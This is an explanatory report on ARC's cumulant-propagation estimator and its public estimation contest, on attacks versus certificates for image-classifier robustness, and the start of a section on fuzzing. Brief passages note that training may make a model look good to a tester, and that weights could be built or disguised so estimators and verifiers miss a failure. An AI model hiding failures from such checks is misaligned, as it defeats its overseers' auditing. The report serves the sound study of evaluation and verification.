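ARC's most developed estimator works on multilayer perceptrons, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple function. The function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers. The inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The task is to compute the network's average output for a given set of weights without running it on any inputs.

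The method, cumulant propagation, summarises each layer's values with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, and fourth-order cumulants roughly measure how peaked it is and how heavy its tails are. For a bell curve, all cumulants beyond the second order are zero. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a maximum order K.

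A network with two inputs is enough to show the steps for K = 2. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. **First weights.** Two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from the weights.
2. **First ReLU.** Negative values become zero. Each neuron's output now has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, which the algorithm computes exactly. For the covariance it uses only the first term of an infinite series, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.150. The true value is 0.180.
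3. **Second weights.** A third neuron receives the first output minus the second. The average is 0 and the estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.150 = 0.382. This step adds no new error, but it passes on the old one.
4. **Second ReLU.** The algorithm treats the difference as a bell curve with a variance of 0.382, which gives an average output of about 0.25.

The true average is about 0.18, so the estimate is almost 40% too high. With the correct covariance it would have been 0.23, so the shortcut in step 2 causes less than a third of the error. The rest comes from the bell curve in step 4. On 35% of inputs the first two neurons both output zero, so the distribution of their difference has a spike at exactly zero, which a bell curve can't represent. Third-order cumulants wouldn't help, because the distribution is symmetrical, but fourth-order ones would reflect the spike.

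Both errors shrink in wide networks. The covariance between two different neurons typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width, and is around 0.06 at a width of 256. At that size, the terms that step 2 leaves out are about 2% of the one it keeps. A sum of 256 contributions also follows a bell curve much more closely than the difference between two does. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm computes it exactly. When ARC's researchers removed this feature and a related correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

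A higher K reduces the error further, but the amount of computation grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering separately. For the third order and above, ARC found a factorized form that is smaller by a factor of n.

### What ARC proved and measured

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves how the method compares with sampling as networks get wider. For a fixed depth and a target mean squared error of ε², the running times are as follows, apart from constant factors:

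| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Factorized cumulant propagation | n/ε², if ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller |

The basic version therefore matches sampling, and the factorized version beats sampling by a factor equal to the width. These guarantees hold on average over networks with independent random weights. The proofs also assume that each neuron applies a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers expect the results to extend to other functions.

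The experiments ran ReLU networks with widths of up to 256 and depths of 2 to 12 on about 17 billion inputs each to establish the true averages. At a width of 256 and a depth of 2, the factorized method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of random sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. At a depth of 4, it was 10 to 100 times lower. At a depth of 8, the method did worse than sampling when it used fourth-order cumulants. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly improved sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, far less than the gain from cumulants in shallow networks.

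Measured by actual running time, cumulant propagation still beat sampling at a depth of 2 but generally did less well. The researchers attribute this to their prototype, which spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, and expect better code to fix it.

They also tested rare events, in networks with a width of 256 and a depth of 4. They changed the last layer so that each neuron outputs 1 if the value it receives is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding 3. Third-order cumulant propagation used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, random sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million, cumulant propagation was off by less than 30%. It beat the alternatives down to about two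 in 100 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

Those alternatives were random sampling, a guess of zero, and two methods that extrapolate the tail from samples, much as activation extrapolation does. None was a search method or an importance sampler, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading the weights would beat search. An importance sampler would have been a natural comparison, because it could follow the gradient of the value that has to exceed 3, as it did with the target's logit in Wu and Hilton's language models.

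The researchers also tested these estimates in training, the application that had kept ARC interested in them. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only cumulant estimates of the error and no sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that a partly trained network is no longer random, so the guarantees don't apply. Another is that the estimator's errors can push in the same direction at every step, while errors from random samples tend to cancel out.

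### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Entrants could use any approach, including sampling, and could have language models write their code. ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Each entry received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd limited the number of arithmetic operations and scored entries by their mean squared error times the share of that limit they used, so lower scores were better. A floor on that share prevented inaccurate methods from winning by using very few operations. The final ranking was to use networks that nobody had seen.

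The warm-up round used networks with a width of 256 and a depth of 8. Phase 1, which carried $50,000 in prizes, raised the depth to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. The compute budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. On the contest's forum, the participant jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), with help from a language model. The survey covers only a small and probably unrepresentative part of the field. One participant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

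One successful approach uses the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output. A formula can therefore account exactly for the length of the input vector, leaving only its direction to be averaged. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random directions with a fixed, very evenly spread set that is the same for every network. By jamesrahenry's count, four teams independently built the same complete set of 66,048 directions. The method still runs the network on concrete inputs and assumes that they represent the rest, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

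The table shows some public results from Phase 1, as jamesrahenry and the participants reported them. All figures are in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling (AIcrowd's reference) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cumulants without sampling (Team Puffi) | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Fixed directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Fixed directions with a cumulant correction (Team Puffi) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
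| Public leader (ednacob), undocumented | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Team Puffi's cumulant method improved on ARC's. On a separate set of networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, and it used a small fraction of the fourth-order method's compute. It still performed clearly worse than plain random sampling.

The top scores in the public ranking warrant more caution. Two entries originally scored about 0.001 and 0.015 in the table's units, far better than any published technique could explain. AIcrowd removed both when it rescored the entries in August, and jamesrahenry found no public explanation. Another participant, mliston, disclosed that one of their scores was invalid because a bug had counted only about half of certain operations.

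The entry that then took first place is also hard to explain. A participant called kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised version of these networks, no fixed set of 66,048 or fewer directions could improve on the popular set by more than about 0.02% if no direction has a negative weight. The leading entry's error was a fifth of what the popular set usually achieves. jamesrahenry guesses that the leading method adapts the weighting of the directions to each network. If so, the best public result came from combining samples with knowledge of the particular network.

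### Why depth hurts

In the two-input example, the error from the first ReLU went into the second ReLU, which added its own error. A network with a depth of 32 repeats this 32 times. According to the write-ups that jamesrahenry surveyed, an error in a layer's estimated averages stays about the same size as it passes to the next layer, so the errors accumulate. One participant, trim_qewas, found that about 95% of the error at a typical layer came from the previous layer.

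ARC conjectures that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by up to 8 for third-order cumulants and by up to 16 for fourth-order ones, which fits the poor fourth-order result at a depth of 8. Random sampling runs each input through the real network, so no approximation error builds up from layer to layer. Its error relative to the spread of the outputs depends only on the number of runs.

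Correcting an intermediate step of the calculation can also make the final answer worse, because some of the errors cancel out. When trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones and changed nothing else, the final answer became 8.5 times worse.

The cumulant method can beat random sampling at greater depths when networks are wider. jamesrahenry compared a basic version of the method with sampling on networks of many shapes. Sampling overtook it at some depth below 24 when the width was 64, but only at a depth of 48 or more when the width was 1,024. The two performed about equally on the networks used in Phase 1. However, this test gave the sampler only as much computation as the cumulant method needed, about 512 runs at a width of 256, whereas the contest allowed 65,000. More computation can reduce a sampler's error but not that of a cumulant method of fixed order, although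 the contest's discount for entries that used less computation made up for part of this difference.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16. The organisers said they did this "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive", which matters when judging whether the contest was fair to both sides. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If ARC's conjecture gives the right scaling, this change alone would reduce the error by a factor of 64 for second-order propagation and 512 for third-order propagation. Samplers gained nothing comparable, because the larger budget again allowed about 65,000 runs of the larger network.

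Even with the change, ARC's existing algorithm for factorized third-order propagation would need about four times the Phase 2 compute budget, according to ARC's formulas. Entrants therefore had to find a method that used less compute or settle for second-order propagation. The organisers also expected a depth of 16 to remain a challenge.

### Why hybrids did well

Sampling is right on average but noisy, because the sampled inputs never represent the whole distribution perfectly. Cumulant propagation has no sampling noise, but it has a small systematic error that grows in later layers. The hybrids used cumulants in the early layers, where they are accurate, to correct or speed up a sampler.

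Suppose a neuron in layer 6 has an average output of 0.52 over the sampled inputs, while the cumulant calculation puts the true average at 0.50. The sample was slightly unrepresentative, so the sampling method can calculate how much the excess of 0.02 affects the last layer and subtract that effect. hyojun_kwon reported that a correction at layer 6 reduced the error by a factor of 2.4 on networks held back for testing.

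A later layer has more bearing on the final output, but the cumulant estimate is worse there. When mliston used nearly exact averages, a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the error, and later layers did even better. But with ordinary cumulant estimates, the correction got worse at later layers.

The gains were also smaller for samplers that were already good. Team Puffi's correction at layer 9 reduced the error of its fixed directions by 18% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Another participant, qi_zhang5, found that a simple correction improved random sampling by a factor of 1.42 but evenly spread sampling by a factor of only 1.04. The evenly spread inputs had already removed most of the noise that the correction targeted.

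Team SOX used the weights to save computation instead. It quickly estimated each neuron's average and spread to identify neurons that almost never output anything and neurons that are almost always active. It skipped the first group and replaced the second with linear arithmetic, which left more of the computing budget for neurons whose activity was uncertain. Several later entries adopted this approach.

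A simpler hybrid runs both methods and averages the answers. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a participant's write-up from Phase 2, weights second-order cumulant propagation at 0.75 and random sampling at 0.25. It reports an error 25% below its baseline on 100 public networks. We would expect this improvement if the two errors were unrelated and the sampler's mean squared error were three times that of cumulant propagation: 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75. The larger weight on cumulants suggests that they had become more useful in the wider networks, at least for this entry, which used 9% of the allowed computation.

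Phase 2 offered another $100,000 in prizes and closed on 17 October 2026. A participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but a search in early December found no official results for either phase. The Phase 1 figures above therefore come from the public ranking, and the order could change on the unseen networks.

### Trained networks

The contest used only untrained networks with random weights. Training creates structure that can break the assumption that high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. ARC encountered this problem in a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. For some choices of those weights, the largest cumulants may be high-order, so ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work.

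ARC also tried a method in which the explanation contains the coefficients of a polynomial that closely approximates the network. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. When ARC described this work in 2025, it could compute the sum by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and it was still looking for a faster way for more ordinary sizes.

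Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He thinks good small examples would be a major success and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Realistic inputs are also a difficulty, because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer accepts that developers will have to learn this from samples. He argues that this is safe because nobody has optimised users' questions to fool a tester, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good.

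An adversary could also choose weights that make the estimator fail, or disguise a network so thoroughly that the finished weights reveal nothing. ARC expects that estimators for trained and adversarially chosen networks will need a record of how the weights were produced. A developer could keep this record for its own models, but an outside auditor who has only the finished weights, as with most downloadable models, would not have it.

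## Do attacks or certificates say more about an image classifier's robustness?

Attacks are far more informative than certificates for large, accurate image classifiers, because verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. The most robust classifier on a widely used leaderboard labels 75% of its test images correctly under a standard set of attacks. The best certified accuracy in a 2026 comparison, for image changes of the same size, is 40%. On smaller networks trained for verification, attacks and certificates give nearly the same accuracy, so today's attacks must miss very little there. But many defences have looked strong only because they were tested with weak attacks, and a valid certificate rules out that error.

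### One image and one limit

Most of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every number by up to a limit ε, usually 2 or 8. Researchers write these limits as 2/255 and 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

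The classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the label is right as long as the margin is positive. The classifier is robust on an image if the margin stays positive for every permitted change. An attack and a verifier limit the smallest margin from above and below:

verifier's limit ≤ true smallest margin ≤ smallest margin the attack found.

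The question stays open when the verifier's limit is negative but the attack finds only positive margins.

Papers usually report three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after the attack searches for a change that causes an error. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Certified accuracy requires a correct label because a certificate shows only that the label is stable, as *Lipschitz Thinking* points out. For example, a classifier may provably label a cat as a truck under every permitted change to the image.

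### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeats one step:

x ← clip(x + s · sign(g)),

where g is the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every colour value moves by the same amount s, up or down, whichever increases the error. The clip function moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.

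Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original, ε is 8 and s is 2. The value may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 100 and the gradient is positive at every step, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there. The attack adjusts all 3,072 values at once this way. Ten steps take about as much computation as ten ordinary training steps on that image, so developers can run the attack throughout adversarial training.

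PGD can get stuck at an image where every small change reduces the error, even though another image in the permitted range produces a much larger error. Testers therefore restart it from several points or combine it with other attacks. AutoAttack, the usual standard, combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose.

### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each number in the network with a range. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, which is 0.9 on the original image. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The neuron's lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4. A ReLU leaves this range unchanged because all of it is positive.

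This range is exact, but the method can lose precision when it combines neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2, which ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, and the margin is the first neuron's output minus the second's. The true margin is 0.3 whatever the attacker does. IBP doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs, so it subtracts the second neuron's highest value from the first's lowest and gets 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7. Because this bound is negative, IBP can't certify the image, even though no attack can succeed.

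Tighter verifiers track some of these connections. The strongest also split the problem into cases, such as "this neuron is active" and "this neuron is inactive", and compute a separate bound for each. With unlimited time, they would determine for every image whether an attack could succeed.

### Randomized smoothing and built-in limits

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the original classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can only slightly change the share of copies that get each label, so a label with a large majority will remain the most common.

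In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved how far the attacker would have to go. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the winning label has a vote share of at least p and every other label at most q, then the winner can't change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If only p is known, q is at most 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 90%, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

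This radius limits the L2 distance between the original image and the changed one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, far outside the radius of 0.32. To certify a radius that large with the same noise, the classifier would have to give a different label on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion, and nobody could run enough copies to confirm that. With σ = 1, a vote share of 96% would be enough, but noise that strong hides most of a small photograph. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the tester estimates the vote share from a sample.

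A different approach is to build the network so that its output can't change much faster than its input. If the scores as a whole move by at most L times the L2 distance between two images, the network is L-Lipschitz, and the label is safe within a radius of

margin / (√2 · L).

A network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.35, and computing it takes only one ordinary run of the network. Standard networks also have some L, and the easy way to bound it is to multiply the limits of all the layers. If each of ten layers can double a change, this bound is 1,024, and the same margin certifies a radius of only 0.0003. Developers therefore keep the limit of every layer at 1. This doesn't work for the attention layers in language models, because there is no such limit on how much they can amplify a change. *Lipschitz Thinking* found no transformer certified at radii comparable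 to those of convolutional image networks.

### What each kind of training produces

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries for ε = 8/255. The most robust, a very large network, was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate under attack. The averages across all entries were 87.5% and 53.4%.

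The best certified results at the same ε are much lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 40.4% for SortNet, a Lipschitz network with a clean accuracy of 54.8%. The paper's method, AD-CERT, reached 35.8%, the highest figure among ReLU networks. Part of the gap between 75% and 40% may come from the tools used to measure robustness, and the two classifiers also differ greatly in size and design.

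A fairer comparison trains the same network in different ways. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, did this with a seven-layer network, and Melis and colleagues used the same design. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 78.7 | 35.9 | about 0 |
| EDAC (improved adversarial) | 79.0 | 42.5 | about 0 |
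| IBP | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| CROWN-IBP (tighter bounds) | 48.3 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| MTL-IBP (attacks and bounds) | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| AD-CERT (attacks, bounds and a teacher) | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The zeros come from only ten images, and the verifier certified none of them despite spending up to 1,000 seconds on each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a larger check on 500 images with up to 600 seconds each. The verifier certified none of the 500 for an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on 41.6% of the test images. For a network trained for the smaller limit of 2/255, it certified 1.2%, although that network withstood attacks on 73.3%.

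Adversarial training gives clearly higher clean accuracy, but its lead in robustness is smaller than it appears on the leaderboard. The PGD network's true robust accuracy is at most 35.9%, because attacks found errors on the rest of the test images. The MTL-IBP network's is at least 35.4%, so the PGD network is at most 0.5 percentage points more robust. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4%, so it is provably more robust than the PGD network on these test images. It could also be more robust than the EDAC network, whose true robust accuracy is between about zero and 42.5%. The attack-trained classifiers with a clear lead in robustness are much larger networks than these.

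Certificates are closer to practical at a perturbation size of 2/255. AD-CERT's network classified 79.2% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.1%, while its adversarially trained teacher classified 88.7% of clean images correctly and withstood attacks on 72.4%. A user who needs a proof would give up 9.5 points of clean accuracy compared with the teacher.

Certificates for L2 distance have also improved with scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a Lipschitz network with 512 million parameters, using extra synthetic images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a total change of 36/255. This allowance is small, since changing one colour value in one pixel by 36 uses all of it. Certified accuracy fell to 55.8% at 108/255. The 20 RobustBench entries for a slightly larger total change of 0.5, or about 128/255, averaged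 76.4% accuracy under attack.

On ImageNet, a much harder collection of larger photographs, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a total change of 36/255. The previous best was 40.7%, from a network that used extra synthetic data. In experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at a total change of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Larger networks improve certified accuracy, as they improve the robust accuracy of attack-trained classifiers, but certified accuracy starts much lower.

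In the 2025 round of the annual verification competition, eight teams ran their verifiers on 25 sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The networks were fixed, so a better score meant that a verifier left fewer cases undecided, not that a classifier was more robust.

### Why certificates cost accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but training for certificates lowers it far more. The most robust RobustBench entry is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 points when comparing each entry with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The seven-layer network reached 91.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 78.7% with PGD and 48.5% with IBP.

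The interval example shows why training for certificates lowers accuracy. A neuron's range extends above and below its normal value by ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values, which in the example was 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. To make the final ranges narrow enough for a certificate, training has to shrink weights or switch neurons off, even where the network needs them to tell a cat from a dog. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained for certificates have fewer active neurons. The ranges' unnecessary width also grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the problem is worst in deep networks.

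Tighter bounds didn't reliably solve this, although they should penalise the network less for failures that can't happen. CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than plain IBP, had lower certified accuracy at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%) and slightly higher certified accuracy at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%). Both were well behind the methods that combine IBP with attacks.

The usual explanation is that training needs a bound that changes smoothly with the weights, because a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a weight change that makes the bound jump. CROWN, the verifier behind CROWN-IBP, puts a straight line under the output of each ReLU whose input can be negative or positive. The line is y = x if the positive part of the input range is longer and y = 0 if the negative part is longer. If a tiny change in the weights shifts a neuron's input range from [−1, 1.01] to [−1.01, 1], the line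 switches from y = x to y = 0, and the lower limit at the negative end jumps from −1 to 0. With plain intervals, the same change only moves the output range from [0, 1.01] to [0, 1].

The best recent methods avoid the problem by using attacks during training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted mixture,

(1 − τ) · error on the attacked image + τ · IBP's limit on the error.

The attack underestimates the worst-case error and IBP overestimates it, so a mixture of the two can be closer to the true value than either. The mixture isn't a valid bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a slower verifier checks the finished network. AD-CERT replaces the error on the attacked image with a term that trains the network to give that image the same scores an adversarially trained teacher gives the original. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on IBP in a test on another set of small photographs, clean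 accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. The methods with the strongest certificates for ReLU networks therefore depend on search.

Some reported progress in this field came from comparing new methods with weak baselines. Mao and colleagues retrained the older methods with better settings and raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 52.9% to 56.0%. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1. De Palma found that learning from a teacher also did little for certified accuracy at 8/255. He suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there, because Lipschitz networks do much better.

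### How much do attacks miss?

On small networks, a verifier can find the smallest change to an image that causes a mistake, and so show what an attack missed. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons that reads handwritten digits. They tried to make it misread each of ten images as each of the nine other digits, for 90 cases in total. In each case, a strong gradient-based attack found a small change that worked. The verifier then checked whether a smaller one existed, and repeated the check with narrower limits until it found the minimum.

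The verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the attack needed an average change of 0.042 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The attack's changes were about 12% larger than necessary on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack found. The attack had usually followed the gradient in the wrong direction at the start, and random restarts didn't help much. When it did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for others on the same image, so several failed attacks on an image are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

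Carlini and colleagues also used the verifier to test adversarial training. In the 35 cases that it finished for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, adversarial training raised the average minimum change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165. The defence therefore made this network about four times harder to fool on average, for any possible attack. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, it made the network easier to fool.

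Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the effect on whole test sets. They wrote each network as a set of linear equations with an on/off variable for every ReLU whose state was uncertain, then had a solver look for a failing image or prove that none existed. For one network design with 4,804 ReLUs, they settled every image in the digit test set at four values of ε, each time with a network trained for certificates at that value. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of images that the network got wrong:

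| ε | Unaltered | Under PGD | True worst case | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.4 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.1 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 43% |

The last column counts only vulnerable images, which the network labels correctly when unaltered but mislabels after some permitted change. PGD's estimate of the total error was nearly right at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 PGD missed more than two in five of the vulnerable images. It was most likely to miss an image when the smallest successful change was close to the limit, because few permitted changes then work.

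The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues checked had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255 allowed. The network misclassified 76.5% of the images either before or after a PGD attack, while the true error rate under the best possible attack was between 77.3% and 77.6%. But the network mislabelled 73% of unaltered images, so this result is weak evidence about classifiers that anyone would use.

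Today's attacks are stronger, and results for networks trained for certificates limit how many vulnerable images the attacks can miss. AD-CERT's network withstood AutoAttack on 36.7% of images at 8/255, and the verifier certified 35.8%. AutoAttack therefore missed a vulnerability in at most 0.9% of all images. At 2/255, the limit is 3.3%. Some of these images are probably robust but went uncertified because the verifier ran out of time.

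No such limit exists for large adversarially trained classifiers. The best evidence that attacks measure their robustness accurately is that different attacks give similar results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested an attack called BETA on leading RobustBench classifiers. BETA did almost as well as AutoAttack with far fewer steps, despite its different design. But both attacks use gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. The exact results on small networks make a large error in these measurements seem unlikely for adversarially trained classifiers, but they can't rule one out.

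### Defences that only stopped weak attacks

Many defences failed because their developers had tested them with an attack that couldn't work. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does 101. Small changes no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD, which relies on the gradient, fails. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the classifier appear robust, but an attacker who pushes enough values across a rounding threshold can still fool it.

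The attacker can run the rounding step normally but ignore it when computing the gradient. This gradient is approximate but usually good enough to guide the attack. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tried such methods in 2018 on nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial training was among the strongest defences in that evaluation. They chose it for their exact test, which confirmed that it made a small network more robust.

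Researchers then began to expect testers to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the newer defences they examined from leading conferences, even though most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Many of the developers' attacks were more complicated than necessary or targeted the wrong part of the defence, and a simpler attack aimed at the weak point worked better.

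These defences show how wrong an attack result can be, but not how often such results are wrong, because Athalye and Tramèr chose defences they had reason to examine. Adversarial training has survived years of stronger attacks with modest losses. RobustBench tries to exclude defences that merely block gradients, and AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients. A high RobustBench score is much better evidence of robustness than a developer's own test was in 2018. It is still evidence only about known attacks, unlike the certified 35.8% for AD-CERT's network.

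### What the hardness of verification implies

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b", giving 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. With similar pieces for "and" and "not", one can build a network that fails only on inputs that solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

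The same proof applies to attacks, because an attack that quickly found a failing input whenever one existed would also solve every puzzle quickly. Search therefore has no general advantage in the worst case. But a failing input is always quick to check, while some robust networks probably have no short proof of robustness.

However, we can conclude little about typical networks from this result. One of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined at ε = 0.1 had an average of 121 uncertain ReLUs per image. That many ReLUs can have up to 2¹²¹ combinations of on and off states, far too many to check one by one, but the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. For most images, simple bounds ruled out nearly all combinations at once.

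Verification time depended more on how a network was trained than on its size. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 uncertain ReLUs on average and took 136 seconds per image. Another network trained for certificates had ten times as many ReLUs in total, but only 312 uncertain ones, and took 46 seconds. Developers can thus make verification easier by training for it, though this lowers accuracy, as described above.

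Exact verification is still impractical for large networks trained in the ordinary way. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gives this as a reason to search for small changes that fool the classifier instead of computing the smallest one. NP-completeness doesn't rule out a better verifier for these networks, because they might have structure it could use. It does mean that no verifier is likely to be fast on every network, and that someone who wanted to hide a failure could build a network on which both attacks and verifiers run out of time.

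## When does fuzzing find more than formal methods, and what does it miss?

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. In ordinary software it usually finds more bugs than formal methods for the same effort, because each test takes a fraction of a second and nobody has to write down exactly what the program should do. Each further bug takes more effort to find than the last, and fuzzing tends to miss failures that only a few particular inputs trigger. Proofs cover those inputs too. When researchers attacked software that came with proofs, they found bugs in the unproved code, the specifications and the verification tools, but hardly any in the proved code.

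### One check, three methods

Consider a program with a single bug:

```
read x, a 32-bit whole number
if x = 305,419,896, crash
otherwise, print x
```

A blind fuzzer picks x at random. Only one of the 2³² possible values causes the crash, so the fuzzer needs 2³² tries on average, or about 4.3 billion. At 10,000 tries a second, that takes five days.

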